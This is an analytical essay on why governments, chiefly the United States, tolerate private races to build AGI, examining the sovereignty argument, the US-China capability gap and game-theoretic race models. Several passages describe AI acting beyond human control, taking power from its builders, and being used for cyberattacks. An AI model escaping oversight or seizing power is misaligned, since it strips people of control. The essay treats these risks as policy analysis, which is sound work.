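# Why governments may tolerate private races to build artificial general intelligence: great-power rivalry and the sovereignty argument

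## What does it mean for a government to tolerate a private race to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work of economic or military value at least as well as people. Several private companies, most of them American, are openly trying to build it, and their governments have mostly let them.

Definitions of AGI vary. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, objects that the common phrase "human-level AI" doesn't specify which human or which ability. He instead defines AGI as a system that has three properties at or above top human level: autonomy (it acts without constant supervision), generality (it copes with almost any subject) and intelligence (it does cognitive tasks well). This is a stricter definition than one that only requires a system to do the work as well as people do. Under either definition, the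 combination matters to a state because a system with all three properties could replace a team of engineers or intelligence analysts, while a system with only two would still need the team.

Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. It remains hypothetical, and Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns American planners not to treat it as a given. However, the Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence" or "SI" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*), so an American official who talks about SI may just mean a chatbot.

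Frontier developers, or "frontier labs", are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In late 2026 the leading ones were releasing models within days of each other. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The Hindi daily Amar Ujala counted 44 models that year from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta alone in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

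### From inaction to active support

A government tolerates a private race to AGI when it could slow or stop its own frontier developers but chooses not to. A government that lacks the legal or practical means to stop a company is powerless rather than tolerant. Toleration comes in degrees, and the United States has provided an example of each.

The mildest degree of toleration is inaction. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress had not attempted a comprehensive AI statute by mid-September 2026. She attributes this to political division, so it is debatable how far Congress chose not to act. Members had outlined new bills by November, but none had yet become law.

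A government can also tolerate a race by regulating it lightly. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to voluntarily let the government examine their models early. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final text gave the government 30 days for its review, down from 90 in an earlier version. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked that earlier version, and Newsday quotes him as saying he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. A second voluntary framework followed in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the large companies had agreed to it at a White House meeting, though the public had yet to see it.

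A government can go further and remove obstacles. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden administration directive on AI oversight. Six months later, his administration published "America's AI Action Plan", a programme to speed up innovation with less federal scrutiny.

Active support lies at the far end. Another of Trump's executive orders, the "Genesis Mission", directs the Department of Energy and various science agencies to adopt AI. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that officials met 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, in December 2025 to coordinate the work. This gives the companies a partner and potentially a very large customer, but it is still some way short of the state paying them to build AGI.

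A single government can do all of these things at once, and it can do them while working hard to slow somebody else. In November 2026 Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not let anyone "stifle SI". Days earlier his Commerce Department had moved to cut Chinese companies off from advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, as Business Standard, in *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, noted. (Accounts of the speech differ in one word that matters. Business Standard has Trump opposing "robust" regulation, Hürriyet Daily News "globalist" regulation, and the second version leaves more room for rules at home.)

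By contrast, a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and released the same week recommends that the state take powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor without human help. A government that used these powers would no longer be tolerating the race.

### External and internal sovereignty

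AGI could threaten either of the two kinds of sovereignty that political theorists distinguish. External sovereignty is a state's freedom from control by other states, and internal sovereignty is its supreme authority over everyone on its territory, including companies.

The external threat can be economic as well as military. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the investor Ian Hogarth cites a warning from Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who once worked for Google China. Lee expected that most countries would be unable to tax the highly profitable AI companies of the United States and China. To support their unemployed, they would have to bargain with one of those two countries for welfare payments, and would become economically dependent on it. Hogarth thought this would amount to a new colonialism.

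The internal threat comes from the companies. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who wrote that technology companies already "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. Segal adds that they could set technical standards that limit what a government can do, or cut off a weaker state's access to computing power or models during a tax dispute. If they reached superintelligence, he thinks, they could launch cyberattacks or build new weapons to seize power.

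Policymakers also speak of "AI sovereignty", usually to mean a country's attempt to control its own chips, data centres and models. This is one possible way to protect external sovereignty, but Segal doubts that middle-sized powers can afford it.

A state that lets its companies race to build AGI may gain power relative to other states but lose power to the companies. The case for tolerating the race therefore has to address both effects.

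### The sovereignty argument

The sovereignty argument is the claim that a state should let its own developers race because a rival's AGI would endanger its independence, while domestic companies remain under its authority. It has no single author. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. AGI would shift power between states.
2. A rival state will continue if ours stops.
3. Private companies are the fastest route to AGI.
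4. The state can still command those companies later.

Therefore the state should not restrain them now.

Different people hold different parts of this argument. Trump stated the first premise in September 2026 when he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Hogarth gives three mechanisms for it. AI could make the country that invests best the richest, give the earliest and heaviest military investor supremacy in war, and speed up science, so that the leading country gets, for example, the first workable fusion reactor. He thought the last might unsettle the world most. The premise depends on a large first-mover advantage, meaning an extra benefit from reaching AGI before a rival does. Usefulness alone is not enough, because electricity was useful too, and countries that adopted it late did not lose their independence. In its strongest form, the premise depends on a decisive strategic advantage, a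 lead big enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Aguirre says that governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership but privately regard AGI as a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. He may well be right, though claims about what officials think in private are hard to check.

The second premise is a conditional forecast of another government's behaviour. Trump assumes it when he says that a slowdown would put at risk an American lead over China (whether that lead exists, and how large it is, is a separate matter). China is developing AI quickly while the United States does the same, but that is little evidence of what China would do if the United States offered to stop. Xi Jinping's public position in 2026 was that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", as The Daily Jagran reported in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',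 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A country that may be behind has little to lose by saying this, but nobody has tested whether China would act on it.

The usual evidence for the third premise is a comparison of spending. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. This overstates the gap, because the federal figure excludes military research and the private figure includes every sort of AI business, most of which has little to do with AGI. Even so, correcting for both would not easily close a gap of thirty to one, which shows that the companies are ahead. It does not show whether a determined state could overtake them. Hogarth himself recalls that the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, went from no employees in 1941 to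 over 100,000 within three years.

The fourth premise was tested in June 2026, when the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar takes this as proof that Washington holds a "kill switch". The government had to use export-control law because the United States has no safety law written for AI. Segal is less confident about who is in charge. He points to a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in which the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the company's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. The government had power over Anthropic but also depended on it. The premise is also about a company that has AGI, which Anthropic did not have when the government banned its models.

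The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. A state must also believe that coming second would be worse than any harm its own companies might cause by hurrying. Advocates of racing tend to leave this fifth premise unstated.

### Where the argument came from

The parts of the argument were in circulation well before any chatbot was capable enough to cause concern. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reported that on 1 September 2017 Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, credits him with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. In his opening remarks that day, which were about technology in general, he told the students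 that Russia needed new advances "to maintain our sovereignty", according to the Kremlin's transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). Together, his remarks contain the argument's first premise and its motive, sovereignty. He did not conclude, however, that everyone should race. According to AP's *Putin* (2017), he also said that it would be very undesirable for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how.

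China's government had already made AI a national goal that July, when the State Council, in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), wrote of seizing a strategic opportunity and building a Chinese "first-mover advantage". China Justice Observer, in *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), summarises the plan's three targets as keeping pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieving major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and leading the world generally by 2030. These targets concern AI as a whole, so they are weak evidence of a Chinese race to AGI in particular, but they do bear on the third premise. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, note that China's technology giants had invested heavily well before the state set any targets, so in China, too, the companies moved first.

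In an essay of June 2018, Hogarth predicted an accelerating arms race in which governments would protect their "national champions", companies headquartered at home that lead the world commercially. He thought that only the United States and China had such companies, and that the companies already had more expertise than any state. He listed nine measures a government might take for its AI industry, from research grants to nationalisation, and expected governments to take more of the drastic ones.

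He also forecast that Washington would spare Google and Amazon from antitrust action because it would care more about its position against China, which is close to a small-scale version of the sovereignty argument. As support, he cited the argument, in notes Mark Zuckerberg had prepared for a Senate hearing, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The forecast was wrong. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023. Fear of China did not give the companies general immunity, which is a reason to doubt that it fully explains leniency over AI.

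Hogarth disliked the future he described. He called nationalism a dangerous path and wanted AI to eventually become a global public good. Three years later, however, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American government, declared that "we must win the AI competition". A critic writing for the AI Now Institute quotes the line as the epitome of AI nationalism, and objects that arms-race talk turns AI development into a contest with one victor.

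### The puzzle

States normally intervene when private actors endanger the public. Aguirre lists technologies on which governments have set firm limits, including nuclear technology, weapons of mass destruction and the bioengineering of humans. States accepted some of these limits for themselves, so they are imperfect precedents for regulating private companies. Companies that handle nuclear material or dangerous pathogens are a closer match, and they are licensed and inspected.

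AI is an even stranger case because the companies themselves are giving the warning. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction. In September 2026, several industry chiefs also supported pacing, a deliberate limit on the speed of frontier development, but Trump rejected it. If a chemical manufacturer announced that its next plant might kill everyone in the country, it would not expect the president to tell it to build faster.

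Perhaps the government does not believe the warning. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, says that on 26 September Trump compared the fear of AI to other supposed hoaxes, including climate change. In the same remarks he said that those who want brakes want to stop American progress while the country is "leading China by a lot". These are two separate reasons, because if the danger is imaginary, a government can justify leaving its companies alone without appealing to great-power rivalry or sovereignty.

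The argument matters for a government that gives the warning some credence but still allows the race. Such a government has to weigh a foreign danger against a domestic one, and the two may be linked. Aguirre contends that nobody could control AI of this kind, and that it would take power away from whoever built it. If so, the first country to reach AGI gains nothing, and the first premise gives it no reason to race. If developers can control such systems, reaching AGI first is valuable, and a government has reason to fear that a rival will do so.

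## Would a rival's AGI threaten a state's independence?

The sovereignty argument's first premise is that AGI would shift power between states. For the argument to work, the shift must give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage, or something close to it, and not just make it richer and better armed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defends the strong form. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.) The paper starts from the familiar idea in international relations that no authority stands above states, so each has to provide for its own security and worries when a rival's power grows faster than its own. It then describes two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries,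 for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but couldn't stop a nuclear power from retaliating. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could disarm even nuclear powers.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a rival with subnuclear dominance might be able to end their independence unless a nuclear ally protected them. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, anyone who argues that Chinese AGI would put America at China's mercy has to defend the harder claim that AGI would bring a strategic monopoly.

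Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a Senate subcommittee a more cautious account, based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, a colleague at the research organisation RAND. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", or gradually shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it. It might also help non-experts build dangerous weapons, or act on its own beyond human control. The race itself might lead frightened governments into war. Only the first two problems involve a rival pulling ahead. The other three would endanger a state even if its own companies won, so Mitre's list supports taking AGI seriously more than it supports racing to build it.

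### How AGI could become power over other states

The most important route is through research, because the other routes depend on it. If an AI system could do the work of AI researchers, its owner could use thousands of copies to design a better system, which would do research even faster. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion". They describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", which would make it more valuable than any single weapon. For a lead to widen in this way, AI would have to carry out whole research projects, including choosing what to try. The extra research would also have to produce better systems despite a limited supply of chips for experiments, and the leader would have to keep the results from its rivals.

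There is good evidence that AI can do part of this work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay of December 2026, notes that AI research is mostly software work, so a model that codes on its own can help to build its successor. Models have become good at coding. In one private test, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 80% of the hidden checks, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the American government.)

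Evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is harder to find in the overall trend. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year in a straight line since September 2024. A strong feedback loop should eventually bend that line upwards, but the bend might appear late because companies can use a model for research months before they release it.

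Cyber operations are the route with the most direct test evidence. Mitre imagines a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to launch a cyberattack in return. The attacker would need to find weaknesses in many enemy systems, exploit them at nearly the same time, and be confident that it had missed nothing important. Mitre asks what Washington would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million elite programmers on demand. That much labour might make it feasible to search every system for weaknesses.

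Current models can attack small, weakly defended networks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests them on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The strongest American models completed 28.5 steps on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there is weak evidence that AI could disable a great power's armed forces. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in their networks, and a country that lost all its computers to the splendid strike Mitre describes might still have its nuclear missiles.

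A strategic monopoly would require a way around those missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several. AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that nuclear submarines could no longer hide, or it might locate every mobile missile launcher on land. It might help design a missile shield that stops any missiles that survived a first strike. Or it might generate deceptions so elaborate that the enemy misjudges what is happening.

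But such a system has to work almost perfectly the first time. One surviving submarine can destroy several cities, and no government can rehearse a disarming strike against a real opponent. AGI could shorten the design work, but a state would still have to build and deploy the sensors and interceptors, possibly in view of enemy satellites. The enemy could respond with decoys or more warheads, or sabotage the project before it was ready. Hendrycks and colleagues present these weapons as possibilities and point to no working example. They also mention "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody can yet foresee. A superintelligence might well invent some, but no test would let a government estimate the odds.

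Economic growth is the slowest route. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI agents would turn capital into labour, so a country with enough advanced chips could run a vast digital workforce and its power would depend less on the size of its population. This route requires AI to replace workers across much of the economy and rivals to remain short of chips. The second condition holds for now. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

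Even so, faster growth would take time to let one country dominate another. Suppose AGI raised one country's growth to 10% a year while its rival's stayed at 3%. The first economy would need more than ten years to double in size relative to the second, and a seven-month head start would increase its relative size by about 4%. Economic growth from a rival's AGI would threaten a great power's independence only if it were far faster than this, or if that power never got AGI itself. Smaller countries have more reason to worry, since they may never build their own.

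### How far behind is China?

Most estimates give the gap as the number of months between an American model reaching a certain score and a Chinese model matching it. They differ in which models they compare and what they test. Several cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, while American companies keep their best models closed. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. Two later estimates come from press articles, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, which describes a count by the engineer Sebastian Raschka that runs to 3 December.

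| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the American model it matched, general ability | About 6 months |
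| UK AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, via HeadTopics | Open-weight models on the day of release, general ability | 2 to 6 months |

Epoch's figure of four months is the easiest to misread, because it compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. The two comparisons overlap, since most leading Chinese companies release their best models openly, but OpenAI has also released an open-weight model and Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max closed. The figure also makes the gap look too small. Epoch AI puts the same gap at 8 points on its index, which the frontier would need about seven months to climb at its usual 14 points a year. The leading closed models had probably just made some unusually large jumps, which can widen the gap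 in points while the lag in months stays short.

The same caution applies to cyber. UK AISI found that open models had narrowed the gap from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. It warned that this did not predict whether they would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, gave an early indication. It reached step 17 of the network attack "The Last Ones" on average, and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, UK AISI and CAISI found that the strongest models achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. Kimi K3 was therefore some way behind the strongest models, though far from harmless.

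Some accounts say the gap has almost vanished. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. It is hard to tell from a percentage gap how far behind a country is, because every good model scores close to full marks on an easy test. The gap in CAISI's results depends heavily on the test. China's GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5% on a set of school olympiad problems, but they scored 42% and 80% on the private programming test.

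Companies' claims about their own models need similar care. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, said in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Zhipu had earlier said that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private programming test.

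Together, the broad comparisons suggest that China's released models are six to eight months behind American ones. The true gap may be larger, and ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months as Washington closes loopholes that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad. But Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model in late 2026, matched an Anthropic model released 64 days earlier. He used a fixed set of benchmarks so that his comparisons would be consistent over time, which leaves out newer tests on which Chinese models do worse.

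None of these figures measures who is closer to AGI. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable", so a country might cross it first without anyone being sure it had.

### When would a few months be decisive?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that because America was only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts". How much a month's lead matters depends on whether AI speeds up AI research.

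Suppose one country is seven months ahead and that AI, once good enough, makes AI research ten times faster. The leader reaches that point first and has seven months alone at the faster pace. In that time it makes 70 months of ordinary progress, or almost six years. In general, if the lead is *L* months and the speed-up is *s*, the leader ends up *s* × *L* months of ordinary progress ahead. If AI doesn't speed up research, *s* is 1 and the lead stays at seven months. The rival then gets the same systems a little later, and the delay would decide few wars.

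Even a large speed-up may not give the leader a permanent lead, because the rival reaches the same point seven months later and speeds up too. When progress slows, because chips run short or the remaining problems are harder, the rival catches up. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader must therefore turn its temporary lead into something lasting, such as a working missile shield or a way to stop the rival's AI programme. Research might run ten times faster, but shipyards and missile factories probably wouldn't. Software is quicker to deploy, so a cyberweapon is the most likely to be ready in time.

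The calculation also assumes that the rival keeps up its ordinary pace without help. Chinese companies now learn a lot from American models, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If an American company stopped releasing its models and used them only for its own research, the gap might grow before any speed-up began. With a gap of 13.5 months, a tenfold speed-up would put the leader more than eleven years ahead.

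No one knows what *s* will be, and governments may act on a guess. Mitre warns that beliefs about first-mover advantage could become as important as the technology. A state that expects a tenfold speed-up has the same motive to race, or to attack first, whether or not it is right.

### Objections from diffusion and control

Mitre's own testimony supports one objection. He told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a new technology well matters more than inventing it first. If so, the country that puts good AI into the most factories and military units would gain more than the country with the best model. China may be well placed to do that. Kyle Chan told a House committee on competition with China that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and are not aiming for AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security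 Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) links China's open release of models to its industrial dominance. Lower prices also help AI spread, and UK AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 to run with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and that electricity can't make up for a lack of advanced chips. She also cites evidence that talent isn't flowing towards China. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

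Hendrycks and colleagues accept that adoption will help determine national strength. Their best reply would be that AGI could do much of the adoption work itself, since a system that can learn any office job needs less reorganisation around it than a new machine. This is plausible for software and paperwork, but less so for power stations or army training. The adoption objection is therefore strong against the economic route and gradual military change, but weak against a cyberweapon, which one agency could use without wider change in society.

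Another objection is that rivals copy quickly, and if copying continues, no country will hold a large lead for long. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that America's advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China close about half of that gap. In ChinaTalk's view, other forms of imitation close more of it. Companies that wait a few months can buy the same specialised training data for much less, and they can learn which research ideas have worked.

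American companies are trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have reduced the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers who tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before its changes and less than 1% afterwards. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Coding is especially hard to protect because users have to see what the model does to their files.

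Rivals can distil a model only if they can use it. A state that wanted a decisive advantage would keep its best model secret, and its rivals would then need to steal the model or find out how it worked. The ease of copying is therefore a good reason to expect a short lead while companies compete for customers, but a much weaker reason to expect one from a secret project.

The most radical objection is Aguirre's claim that AGI would take power away from whoever built it. He argues that developers can't reliably predict what an AI system will do, because they train it to reach goals without specifying how. They can't read its reasoning from the billions of numbers inside it, and a superhuman system might work hundreds of times faster than the people supervising it.

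This may not be true of all AGI. Aguirre's argument is strongest for superintelligence. People might still be able to supervise a system that roughly matches human experts, at least for a while, and a government might gain a great deal from it before losing control of anything. Aguirre himself thinks that "Tool AI", meaning powerful systems that lack the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, could strengthen national defence and remain under control. This suggests that a state could compete by racing to build better tools and stopping short of AGI.

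A rival's AGI could still be dangerous even if his objection is right. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state too. A government therefore has reason to fear a rival's project whether or not AGI can be controlled, but building its own AGI sooner offers protection only if control is possible.

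## When does slowing down cost a government more than racing?

A government can believe that a race to AGI endangers everyone and still decide to race, because it expects its rival to race anyway. Whether this makes sense depends on how much worse it is to reach AGI second, how much danger the race adds, and how the rival would respond to restraint. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how these factors interact, but it can't provide estimates of them.

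### The security dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If a country builds missiles only to deter an invasion, its neighbour can't be sure of that and builds missiles too, which leaves the first country with more to fear than before. The problem is worst when weapons for defence look the same as weapons for attack. AI fits this description well, since a model that can find weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's.

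The prisoner's dilemma is harsher. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it.

States in a security dilemma may hold back if they can reassure each other. Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a suspect who was certain of his partner's silence would still betray him. Whether reassurance could slow an AGI race therefore depends on which of these the race resembles.

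### A model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a simple model that answers this question for any given set of stakes. Two equal countries each choose, once and in secret, between baseline and accelerated development. Acceleration is faster because it shifts resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first. The model has four quantities:

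- *A* is the payoff for arriving first.
- *B* is the payoff for arriving second. It is positive, because a latecomer can still adopt the technology.
- *c* is the cost of a risky AGI. Both countries pay it if either one accelerates. It covers loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.
- *x* is the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating one, and is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.

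Suppose first that the rival sticks to baseline. A country that does the same expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it accelerates, it expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the net benefit of accelerating:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

The first part, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is the gain from speed, *G*. It equals the extra chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning. Accelerating against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *c*.

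If the rival accelerates, a baseline country expects *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*, and an accelerating one expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*. The difference is *G*. The cost *c* cancels because the rival has already imposed it on both countries. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to a rival that accelerates.

If *G* is greater than *c*, each country should accelerate regardless of what the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *G* is less than *c*, each should match the other, and they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, meaning that neither country gains by changing course alone.

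If we use the made-up values *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, then *G* = 0.2 × 60 = 12.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 8 | Payoffs if *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates alone | 74 for it, 50 for its rival | 62 for it, 38 for its rival |
| Both accelerate | 62 each | 50 each |

When *c* is 8, a country gains 4 by accelerating against a restrained rival and 12 by accelerating against a racing one. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 62 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 70. When *c* is 20, a country that breaks mutual restraint loses 8, so it has no reason to cheat. But if its rival races, it gets 38 by holding back and 50 by racing too.

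The same payoffs determine how much a government must trust its rival for restraint to make sense. Holding back is the better bet if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than *G* ÷ *c*. That threshold is 60% with a cost of 20 and 20% with a cost of 60. With a cost of 8, it is 150%, so no amount of trust is enough.

Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out the risk of an accident. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for an accident, so a government can't use it to work out when the danger of racing outweighs the fear of domination.

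### When the race lasts for many rounds

Because countries face this choice repeatedly, Abraham and colleagues also model a race in rounds. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability *p*, in which case the countries earn an interim return from the AI they have so far and play again. If AGI does arrive, they receive the payoffs above and the game ends.

In the simplest version, each country picks one policy and sticks to it. Let *r* be how much more a country earns per round when both hold back than when it accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is stable if

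((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*G* − *c*) < *r*

In the prisoner's dilemma above, *G* − *c* = 4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the payoff per round from careful development has to exceed the payoff from defecting by only about 0.4, but at a 50% chance it has to exceed it by 4. Restraint is therefore easier when AGI seems far away, the first-mover advantage is small and the shared cost is high.

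However, this assumes that careful development earns more in the meantime. That is a strong assumption, since the faster developer usually has better products to sell, but it might hold if hasty products caused accidents and drove customers away. If speed earns more, restraint can last only when *c* is greater than *G*, and it is harder to sustain when AGI is distant, because there are more rounds in which to profit from speed.

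Threats can help countries keep an agreement to hold back. Under a "grim trigger", both hold back until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate for good. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the interim return is 5 each when both hold back, 4 each when both accelerate, and 7 for a country that accelerates alone. With *c* = 8 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, keeping the agreement is worth 115 and breaking it about 102. With a 70% chance, keeping it is worth 72, slightly less than the 73 from breaking it.

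The agreement therefore fails when AGI is close, which is when it matters most. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* fixed but acknowledge that it might change as technology advances. If governments expect *p* to fall, they may expect the agreement to collapse later and see less point in keeping it now. The threat also works only if each country can detect when the other accelerates.

### Does restraint make the world safer if a rival is racing?

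The RAND model assumes that one racing country creates as much danger as two. This strong assumption is why racing is always the best reply to racing in the model.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race already under way, in which each state decides whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Suppose AGI is worth 50 to the winner, costs 10 to deploy, and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that does 500 in damage to each country. The first to deploy expects (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 500) − 10 = −70. The other country gets no prize but shares the risk, so it expects −100. Deploying first is better by 30, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −170 and −200, and deploying first would still be better by 30. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide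 region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

The result follows from its premises but depends heavily on them. Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy and leaves out the case in which both wait, on the grounds that the rival's acceleration is the default once a race has begun. His result is therefore a version of the case above in which the rival accelerates, and it doesn't show that a government should start a race or that it couldn't end one. Tan also assumes that more time for research makes AGI safer. If one state's waiting led the other to hurry less, it would reduce the danger for both.

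A small change to the RAND model reverses its conclusion. Suppose one racing country imposes a cost of 20 but two impose a cost of 35, because each cuts more corners under pressure. A country that faces a racing rival now gets 38 by holding back and 35 by racing. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the limitations of their model.

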